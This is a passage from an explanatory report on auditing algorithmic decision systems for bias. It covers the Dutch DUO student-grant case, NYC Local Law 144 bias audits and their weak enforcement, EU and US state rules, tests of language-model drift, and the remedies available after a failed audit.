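*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) points out that the standard estimate of racial disparity is unbiased only if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. That condition fails if a caseworker treats two neighbours with the same surname differently because of their race, which is the kind of discrimination an auditor may be looking for.

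The result also depends on how certain the estimate must be before the auditor assigns someone to a group, according to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018). *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally cannot determine the exact size of a disparity. An auditor who has to rely on them should report a range and check the method on a sample of people who have stated their race. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) sensibly suggests using estimates to fill gaps while an organisation collects more self-reported data.

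### Searching without group labels

An auditor can also search for clusters of people whom a system treats unusually badly, and then find out who they are. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried this on a system run by DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants.

From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple points system, with no machine learning, to help find students who claimed a grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. It gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based only on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk". Staff then chose whom to investigate.

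The search begins with all students in one cluster. At each step, the software picks the cluster in which the chosen outcome, here a high-risk label, varies most, and splits it in two by grouping students with similar characteristics. It stops when further splits would make the clusters too small. Such a search can find differences that are due to chance, so Holstege and colleagues searched 80% of the data, tested the differences on the other 20%, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

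For 2014, the search divided 214,599 students into three clusters:

| Typical students | Number | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More often vocational, living near parents** | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| **More often in higher professional education** | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| **University only, usually living far from parents** | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The researchers estimated the last column rather than taking it from the search. They used totals that Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied for each combination of education, age and distance. A non-European background means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

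The result is less impressive than it looks because the search used the same three facts as DUO's points system, so it was likely to rediscover the system's rules. A reader of the scorecard could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score highly. Showing the link to migration background, which made this a discrimination finding, required the official figures. The method may be more useful for models with dozens of inputs, whose effects are harder to work out by reading the rules.

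The researchers also measured how often the system labelled students high risk rather than how often it was wrong, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the students. Several of the researchers worked for Algorithm Audit, the Dutch foundation that had carried out the original audit, so they were testing the method on a case whose answer they already knew.

### What the official data added

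Algorithm Audit's first report, in March 2024, had no official figures on students' origins. Until then, evidence about migration background had come from surnames and impressions, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Statistics Netherlands supplied the figures in May, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to follow students through the whole process.

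In 2014, the points system labelled students with a non-European background high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then selected them for home visits 6.2 times as often. They were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse.

The official data therefore confirmed the pattern in the clusters, but also revealed a larger disparity that the clusters could not show. Even among students labelled high-risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. An auditor with only the code would have seen three apparently neutral facts and missed this disparity, which arose after the scoring.

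Algorithm Audit found no evidence that prejudice among individual officials was responsible. Work instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from visits. Algorithm Audit could not establish whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often, because DUO's random sample was too small.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health. This protects people from misuse of the data, but it can also prevent an organisation from finding out that it discriminates. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, permits some use of such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Holstege and colleagues warn that how the two laws fit together is still uncertain. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), the EU has since finalised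 its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital rules. An auditor should therefore check the current wording before relying on the AI Act's exception.

The DUO audit shows one way to study students' origins without revealing any individual student's origin to the auditors. Statistics Netherlands calculated the figures in a secure environment, rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. As a result, the auditors could not analyse individual cases or very small groups.

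Trade secrecy is a separate obstacle, as the auditor in Barcelona found. Casper and colleagues describe safeguards that would let auditors examine a model without leaking it. Auditors can run their tests through a remote interface that doesn't let them copy the model. They can also work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can require confidentiality, as they do in financial auditing.

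In another arrangement, auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the operator runs the tests on the real ones. This protects privacy and trade secrets, but it depends on trusting the operator, as Amsterdam's remote tests for reporters did. Confidentiality terms should leave the auditor free to publish the findings, as the pymetrics agreement did.

### Researcher access under EU law

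These safeguards make access safer, but they don't require anyone to grant it. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does require access, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers can ask them for data to study "systemic risks" in the EU and the measures taken against those risks, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

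The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess risks, including discrimination. The threshold is 45 million users in the EU, and about 25 platforms have met it, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). They include LinkedIn, and in August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

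A researcher might therefore use Article 40 to study how LinkedIn distributes job advertisements. The article gives no access to a welfare agency's fraud model, a hospital's risk scores or a small vendor's CV-screening software. Even on the platforms it covers, the scope of access is disputed. The Act never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms interpret the word narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised figures.

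### Why a result expires

Even with full access, an auditor describes a system as it was during a particular period. Drift, a new threshold or new instructions to caseworkers can make the result out of date, even if the model stays the same.

Deployers that rent a language model face a further problem, because the provider can change the model without their involvement. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how much this matters. Language models read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled sex and origin. The test ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all.

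Of the four models tested in 2025, providers had retired two by the following September, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the test. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could still be tested under the same name. In 2025 it had offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders, and a year later the difference was about €13,000. Its earlier preference for French names over white American names had disappeared.

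There is limited evidence that GPT-4.1 itself changed. Taken together, its nine measured effects differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), but no single change passed the strictest test. Although the prompts were identical, the 2025 records do not confirm which model answered. Each model was also retested only once, after five weeks, which is not enough to establish how much its results normally vary.

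All the models favoured founders from elite universities, but not always in the same way. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the rest. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap between the two groups in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who remeasured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

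These gaps show that an audit of one model can be a poor guide to its successor. They do not establish discrimination, because university is not a protected trait and investors may have legitimate reasons to consider it.

### Repeating the audit when the model changes

Deployers cannot rely on providers to warn them in time. Facchini examined the policies of six companies and found notice periods ranging from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three before withdrawing one of the models in the test. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one model to a newer model and disclosed this in a changelog, not in the model's responses.

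Facchini proposes that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that providers be required to announce changes. Deployers should use a fixed version where they can, keep the exact test prompts and repeat the audit whenever the model changes. New York City, by contrast, accepts an audit of hiring software for up to a year. Facchini's paper also suggests auditing several generations of a provider's models together to find biases that persist. This could show an employer what to look for but could not replace a test of the current model, because standards such as the four-fifths rule depend on the size of a gap.

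Version records would not reveal every change either. Over five weeks, the elite-university gap in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 grew noticeably although the recorded version stayed the same. This may have been ordinary variation between runs, but a deployer could not have used the version record to find out. A paired test of about 500 CVs is cheap to rerun, so an employer could repeat it every month as well as after each announced change.

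## Audits required by law

Few organisations will pay for an audit that might embarrass them, or repeat it whenever a model changes, unless the law requires it. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) was the first law to require audits of commercial hiring software. Enforcement began in July 2023. The law has run for more than three years and three outside groups have examined how it works, so it is the best available test of whether compulsory audits achieve anything.

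### Which tools the New York law covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the detailed requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of it within the past year.

Software counts as such a tool only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights. A points system with weights set by hand, like the one DUO used to look for misuse of student grants, would probably not qualify.

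The law also applies only if the employer uses the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. An employer that gives a software score and a recruiter's rating equal weight is therefore not covered, even if another employer using the same software is.

The law covers only jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or remote jobs attached to one, and it protects only people who have applied. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer needs no audit for software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite. Anyone that software passes over never becomes an applicant, so no audit will count them.

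### What the auditor measures

If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. Many tools only give scores, and for these the rule uses a different measure:

scoring rate = group members who score above the median ÷ group members scored

The median is the middle score of the whole sample, so about half of all applicants are above it. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

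The median makes different tools easy to compare, but few employers use it as their cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio in the published audit would be 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the real ratio is 0.25.

Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants, which can come from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer that has used the tool before can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data, but the rule sets no minimum amount. As the pymetrics records showed, an acceptable pooled ratio can hide adverse impact in individual positions.

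When there are too few real records, the auditor can use test data, and DCWP has set no requirements for how to produce them. DCWP does forbid auditors to infer applicants' race or sex. This avoids the distortions of estimating race from surnames and addresses, but it excludes applicants who do not state their race from the calculation.

### What employers must publish, and what they need not do

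The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, or link to one. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but DCWP says employers do not have to provide one.

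The rule does not require employers to act on an audit's results, whatever they are. In one of the rule's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, and the employer has fully met its auditing duty. The ratio for Asian women is based on 12 applicants, three of whom scored above the median, and the rule does not require a significance test. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

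The required audit also leaves out much of what earlier checks in hiring and medicine found. The law does not require anyone to test whether the scores predict good work, or whether the tool disadvantages older or disabled applicants. Employers do not have to send the results to the city, and the law places no duties on the vendor.

### Few employers published anything

Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that a legal publication had found public audit results from five companies through searches and tips. That autumn, Wright and colleagues conducted a more systematic search for *Null Compliance* (2024). They trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the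 employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Some summaries of the study give lower numbers, 14 audit reports and 12 notices, because they count only the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York at the time. Several employers had published the same report as their software vendor, so there were only 13 distinct reports.

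These figures do not show that 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs is outside the definition. Some may also have emailed their notices, which the students would not have seen. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are breaking the law or exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

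The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants. Even so, probably more than one large employer in 20 relied on screening software. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages in search of an audit report, and some employers had put theirs in a website footer or among privacy notices. This suggests that the people an audit is meant to inform seldom see it, even when it is published.

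The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not match that count.) Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their search began, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

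### What 116 audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*, spending hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

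In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This share is much higher than the earlier nine in 386 partly because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 41% of full audits would contain at least one such ratio. The later collection also covers another year of reports. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

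The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed people whose race or sex nobody had recorded, and in several these people outnumbered everyone else. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could have had. If x people are missing, and all of them belong to one group, that group's true rate lies between

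selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected every missing person, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. The calculation leaves the other groups' rates unchanged.

The same method works on the first example in DCWP's rule. In that example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 people have no recorded race or sex.

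| Assumption about the 250 missing people | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore them, as the rule allows** | 170 of 390 (43.6%) | 0.84 |
| **All are Black, none selected** | 170 of 640 (26.6%) | 0.51 |
| **All are Black, all selected** | 420 of 640 (65.6%) | 1.27 |
| **38 are Black, none selected** | 170 of 428 (39.7%) | 0.77 |

The last row assumes that Black applicants are as common among the missing people as among the rest. Under that assumption, an apparent pass could still be a failure.

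In the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to one group, and 28% could have been under the milder assumption in the table's last row. These figures count ratios that might be below 0.8 and do not estimate how many tools discriminate. In the example, the ratio is still 0.8 if the tool selected only seven of the 38 missing Black applicants (18%), compared with 44% of those who stated their race. A gap that large is unlikely unless people who withhold their race differ greatly from those who state it. But an employer cannot advertise 0.84 as proof that its tool passes when a quarter or more of such ratios might be below 0.8.

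About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real hiring. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not measure how the hiring tool treated applicants. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Auditors also differed in how they calculated impact ratios. A correctly calculated ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, usually because the auditor had excluded some groups when choosing the comparison group. Several companies using HireVue's tools, including JetBlue and Pfizer, appeared to have posted results from the same analysis. The law allows this because companies may pool their data, but readers can't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the results.

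Employers did not reliably repeat their audits either. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 reports from 2023 and found only 13. Some of these seemed to reuse data from the period the first report covered. Others had replaced the old report at the same web address, which erased the record of what the employer had published before.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

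DCWP had examined 32 companies with published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell and the ACLU of employers that had published something, so neither count covers employers that published nothing, where the most serious violations are likely to be.

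DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and very few arrived. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone helpline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, many cases would go unreported, because applicants can rarely tell that software has rejected them, let alone whether the employer gave its output more weight than any other factor.

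The department's commissioner at the time told the city council, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), that the department lacked expertise in artificial intelligence and discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. It could have asked the city's technology office for help, but according to the Comptroller it seldom did when judging whether companies had complied.

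DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to look into why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because the agency had hardly looked for any.

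Under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, DCWP has since gained money and staff, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from a law firm, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine has also emphasised enforcing existing laws in his plans for regulating AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). DCWP's capacity to enforce the hiring law is growing, but much of the recent activity concerns prices and subscriptions, and there is little public sign yet of penalties for missing or poor bias audits.

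### Why an employer might stay silent

An employer that reads the law carefully may conclude that publishing an audit is riskier than not publishing one. The employer decides whether the law covers its software, and outsiders have no formal procedure for challenging that decision. If it decides that the law applies, it has to pay for an audit and post numbers that could help someone sue it for discrimination.

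Wright and colleagues put the largest penalty for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, or $1,500 a day. If an employer thinks it has a one in 50 chance of having to pay that, the expected cost of not publishing is about $11,000. If publishing a ratio of 0.7 would add a one in 100 chance of a lawsuit costing $3 million, the expected cost of publishing is $30,000, plus the auditor's fee. The probabilities and the cost of the lawsuit are invented, but not publishing is cheaper across a wide range of values, as long as enforcement is weak.

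The total penalty could be much higher, because under the New York City Administrative Code (2021) each failure to notify a candidate is a separate violation. An employer with thousands of applicants could in theory owe millions of dollars, but employers have been unlikely to be caught.

Lawyers' advice reflects these incentives. DLA Piper suggests that companies consider having outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege, which normally keeps the findings out of court, and fix any gaps before they become liabilities. This may well lead to better tools, but applicants and regulators might never see the most informative audit an employer commissions.

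The published audits are a poor sample of the hiring software in use, because employers with good results have more reason to publish, while those with bad results can decide that they are exempt, withhold the report or stop using the tool. So even a steady rise in published ratios would not show that hiring had become fairer.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the New York rule, auditors are not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, if they work for the employer or vendor, or if they have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor, so these are in effect second-party audits. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and auditors do not need a licence.

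An audit paid for by the client can be honest, but the payment gives the auditor a reason to interpret doubtful points in the client's favour. The rule leaves many such points, including which data to pool and when to switch to test data. An auditor known to be strict may lose business to a lenient one. The auditor may also depend on the vendor for records that the employer has never held.

Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses a narrow or weak audit to suggest that its system is fair. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples. One report relied entirely on test data and marked every result green, for "clear". A vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", but the public version did not state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor passed tools even though most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found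 no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. The charge is fair in these cases but not for every company that published an audit, since some posted low ratios that they could have withheld.

Financial auditing has faced the same conflict of interest for much longer. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars the auditors of listed companies from selling them many other services, and requires a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. It also created a public board that inspects auditors' work. Companies still pay their auditors, so the reform relies on independent selection and inspection to limit the conflict. New York's hiring law doesn't require independent selection of auditors or provide for inspection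 of their work.

Researchers have tested a bolder remedy in pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite research that found false data from companies and from the third-party auditors they had hired. In one of those studies, published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The researchers assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

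Unlike a chimney measurement, a hiring bias audit can be repeated only if the employer has kept the applicants' records. Apart from this, the Gujarat design would transfer quite easily to hiring. A city could charge a fee to every employer that uses screening software, assign auditors from a pool and redo a random sample of the calculations.

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The EU has gone further with online platforms than any US jurisdiction has with hiring. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each of the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks such as discrimination. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

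Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes. The company then has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify doing something else. It must later publish the audit and its response. Auditors may not have sold the company related services in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

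The Act improves on New York's law by requiring the audit to reach a conclusion and the company to respond to it. A regulator also decides which platforms are covered, based on their number of users, so companies cannot exempt themselves. But each platform still selects and pays its own auditor, and the standard is often vague because the Act does not define when a company has reduced a risk enough. An audit of LinkedIn could examine how the company manages the risk of discrimination in showing job advertisements, but it would not reveal whether a particular employer's screening software rejects women more often than men.

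### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers decision systems more directly, classing many of those used in hiring, welfare, credit and policing as "high-risk". Vendors of these systems will have to examine training data for bias, test for accuracy, keep technical documents and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies and some private deployers will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using one.

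For most of these uses, the vendor assesses its own compliance. Outside bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems, such as face recognition. The Act will therefore produce many first-party checks, which regulators can demand to see, but few independent audits.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed above. The delay gives standards bodies time to write the technical standards that vendors will follow, and it also lets vendors sell systems without the checks for another 16 months.

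### US states choose notices over audits

Other US legislators have followed New York in regulating automated employment tools, but most have not adopted its audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, requires employers to tell people that a tool is in use, what it is for and which data it analyses, but does not require a bias audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). However, a court or the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's testing for bias when judging a discrimination claim.

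Illinois has taken almost the opposite approach to New York, which requires a measurement but does not forbid any result. Since January 2026, Illinois employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or use postcodes as a proxy for one, but nobody is required to measure that effect. Employers must also tell workers that they use AI, although the state has postponed the detailed rules on how to do so.

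California applies its existing discrimination law to automated hiring. Rules in force since October 2025 require employers to keep relevant records for four years, and make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of testing, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Separate privacy rules require businesses to assess the risks of automated decisions and, from January 2027, to give people notice and in some cases a way to opt out. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes employers' obligations there as increasingly complex. None of these rules requires a public audit like New York's.

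Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required deployers of high-risk systems to carry out yearly impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. After strong opposition from businesses, the legislature delayed the law and then, in 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that relies on notices and explanations to the people affected. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

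Counting bias tests as evidence is an inexpensive way to encourage them, because an employer that has looked for bias and fixed it can use that in its defense. But this works only if employers expect to end up in court, and federal enforcement has become less likely. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the EEOC plans to go further by withdrawing its part of the 1978 guidelines. This leaves enforcement largely to states, cities and private lawsuits.

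With the federal retreat, a New York employer that publishes a low impact ratio runs less risk of federal enforcement. That weakens one reason for hiding the ratio, but it also gives employers and vendors less reason to improve it. The city's rule has its own definition of the impact ratio, so it would still work if the guidelines were withdrawn. But it takes its racial categories from a form on which employers report their workforce to the EEOC, and the city would have to amend it if that form were discontinued.

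### What would make a mandate work

New York's experience suggests that lawmakers should first fix the rules on which software is covered. A law could require every employer above a certain size to file a short annual declaration of which screening software it uses and whether it considers that software covered, with reasons. Anyone could then identify an employer that violated the law by not filing. The definition of covered software should depend on what the software does to applicants, such as scoring or rejecting them, rather than how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

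Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the regulator, which would publish them together in a format that computers can read. Old reports would remain available, and each would identify the version of the tool audited. This would cost little, and would spare job seekers and researchers the kind of search in which most of the Cornell students failed.

Audits should measure selection rates as each employer uses its tool, at the employer's own cut-off and for each position with enough applicants, with pooled figures as a supplement. The report should include the range of ratios that are possible given the missing data. An auditor could narrow that range by asking a sample of non-respondents about their race and sex and keeping the answers from the employer.

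The law should require a response to a bad audit result. Automatically banning tools with a ratio below 0.8 would be a mistake, because a low ratio can have an innocent cause and vendors can tune a model to pass. A duty to investigate and publish a response, as European platforms have, would avoid both problems. Some protection from liability might also persuade employers to look harder for disparities, but it has to be narrow. Only employers that promptly fix the disparities they find should get some credit, and applicants should keep their right to sue an employer that leaves a known disparity in place, even if it paid for an audit.

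Laws requiring audits don't work without a regulator that has some expertise and looks for violations itself. Checking 50 randomly chosen employers a year, with the power to inspect their software, would probably have revealed more than waiting for complaints did.

Employers have reasonable objections. New York's definition of a covered tool is so vague that two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a tool is covered, and a company that guesses wrong risks daily fines. Judging a company by ratios calculated from small groups can also be unfair. In the first example in DCWP's rule, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The 2% exclusion deals with some of these cases but leaves small groups without any protection. Reporting a significance test beside each ratio would be better.

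The cost of audits is the harder objection to answer. An employer may have to pay every year to audit software it did not build, using records that only the vendor holds, while a competitor declares itself exempt. Pooled audits exist partly to share this expense, and abolishing them would burden small employers most. It would be fairer to require the vendor to test its tool across all its clients, position by position, and each employer to report only its own cut-off and results. New York City cannot easily impose duties on vendors based elsewhere, which is one reason it placed them all on employers. A state or national legislature would be better able to regulate those vendors.

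## What happens after an audit finds a problem

Even if the law requires an organisation to respond to a bad audit result, someone still has to choose the response. The main remedies fix different problems, and most affect only future decisions.

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **New label** | A system that predicts the wrong thing | Mistakes in predicting the new label |
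| **Retraining or reweighting** | Patterns learned from old or biased examples | A badly chosen label |
| **Moved threshold** | Too many false positives, or too many false negatives | Often, the ratio between groups |
| **Less discriminatory alternative** | A gap that the organisation could have avoided | Any gap that no workable method avoids |
| **More human review** | Mistakes that a reviewer can recognise | Delay, and the reviewer's own bias |
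| **Withdrawal** | Future harm from the system | The faults of whatever replaces it |
| **Compensation** | Part of the loss to people already harmed | The system itself |

The right repair depends on what caused the problem. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost had to be trained to predict something other than cost, because predicting cost more accurately would have preserved the fault. A repair also needs to be tested on new people. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model looked fairer on old applications, but showed the opposite bias in its pilot.

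Suppose the invented benefits agency raises its threshold and is left with 15 false positives, ten of them minority claimants. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 3.3% for the minority (10 of 300) and from 5% to 0.8% for everyone else (5 of 600). Far fewer families face a mistaken check, but the minority's rate is still four times as high, and the agency misses 25 more incorrect claims. A separate threshold for each group could close the gap, but it would treat people differently because of a protected trait. US law forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

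A less discriminatory alternative is another method that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Developers can often train several models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Suppose a second model also flags 150 claims and finds 60 of the 100 incorrect ones, but its 90 false positives are 35 minority claimants and 55 others. Its false positive rates are 11.7% for minority claimants and 9.2% for others. The agency would find as many incorrect claims with the same number of checks, so it would struggle to justify keeping the first model.

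Some alternatives don't require a model. The agency could rewrite a confusing form so that fewer people make mistakes, or check 150 claims at random, which would give honest claimants in both groups the same 15% risk of being checked. But random checks would find only about 15 incorrect claims and burden about 135 honest families instead of 90.

Human review helps only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to overrule the software. Toeslagen's caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score, and doctors corrected little of the hospital algorithm's bias. An auditor should therefore measure the decisions people make after review, rather than assume that having a reviewer fixes the problem.

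### Repairing harm already done

Changing a system does not undo the harm it has already caused. Toeslagen's model stopped using nationality in 2018, but the Dutch state was still handling parents' compensation claims more than seven years later. After Australia stopped raising new Robodebt debts, it had to decide separately to cancel the old ones.

To repair the harm, an organisation has to find the people affected, tell them, reconsider their cases and restore what they lost. It may also owe them compensation for the consequences, such as interest on a loan a family took out when its benefit stopped.

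Finding the people harmed can be difficult because a statistical audit estimates how many extra people were flagged without identifying them. If the agency had flagged honest minority claimants at the same 5% rate as everyone else, it would have flagged 15 instead of 60, but nobody can tell which of the 60 are the extra 45. The simplest solution is to reopen every case in which a flag led to a stopped payment, whatever the claimant's group.

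Hiring is harder still, because no record shows who would have got the job. With equal recommendation rates, pymetrics's models would have put forward thousands more applications from Black people, but there is no record of which ones. A court can estimate the total loss and divide it among the rejected applicants. If discrimination deprived a group of 100 of them of five jobs, each worth $20,000 in lost earnings, dividing the loss equally gives each applicant $1,000. That is far too little for the five who would have been hired and a windfall for the other 95, but it makes the employer pay for the harm.

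All this depends on old records. If an organisation deletes a faulty model and its scores, it may stop the harm but also destroy the evidence needed by the people the model harmed.

### Did *Gender Shades* change the products?

The best-known evidence that an audit can change what companies do comes from Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019). In 2018 they tested newer versions of the three products from *Gender Shades* on the same photos. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows how often each product got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong.

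| | Named in *Gender Shades* | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| **IBM** | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| **Face++** | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| **Amazon** | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| **Kairos** | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Overall error rates in 2018 were between 0.5% and 4.4% for the three companies named earlier, compared with 8.7% for Amazon and 6.6% for Kairos. Neither Amazon's nor Kairos's product made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

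The figures fit the idea that public criticism made the companies act, but they do not prove it. The companies named were not chosen at random, and the comparison covers only five companies. Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 figures, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The named companies may also have already been developing better versions. And because the second audit reused the benchmark, developers could have tuned their products to it, in which case the gains on other faces would be smaller.

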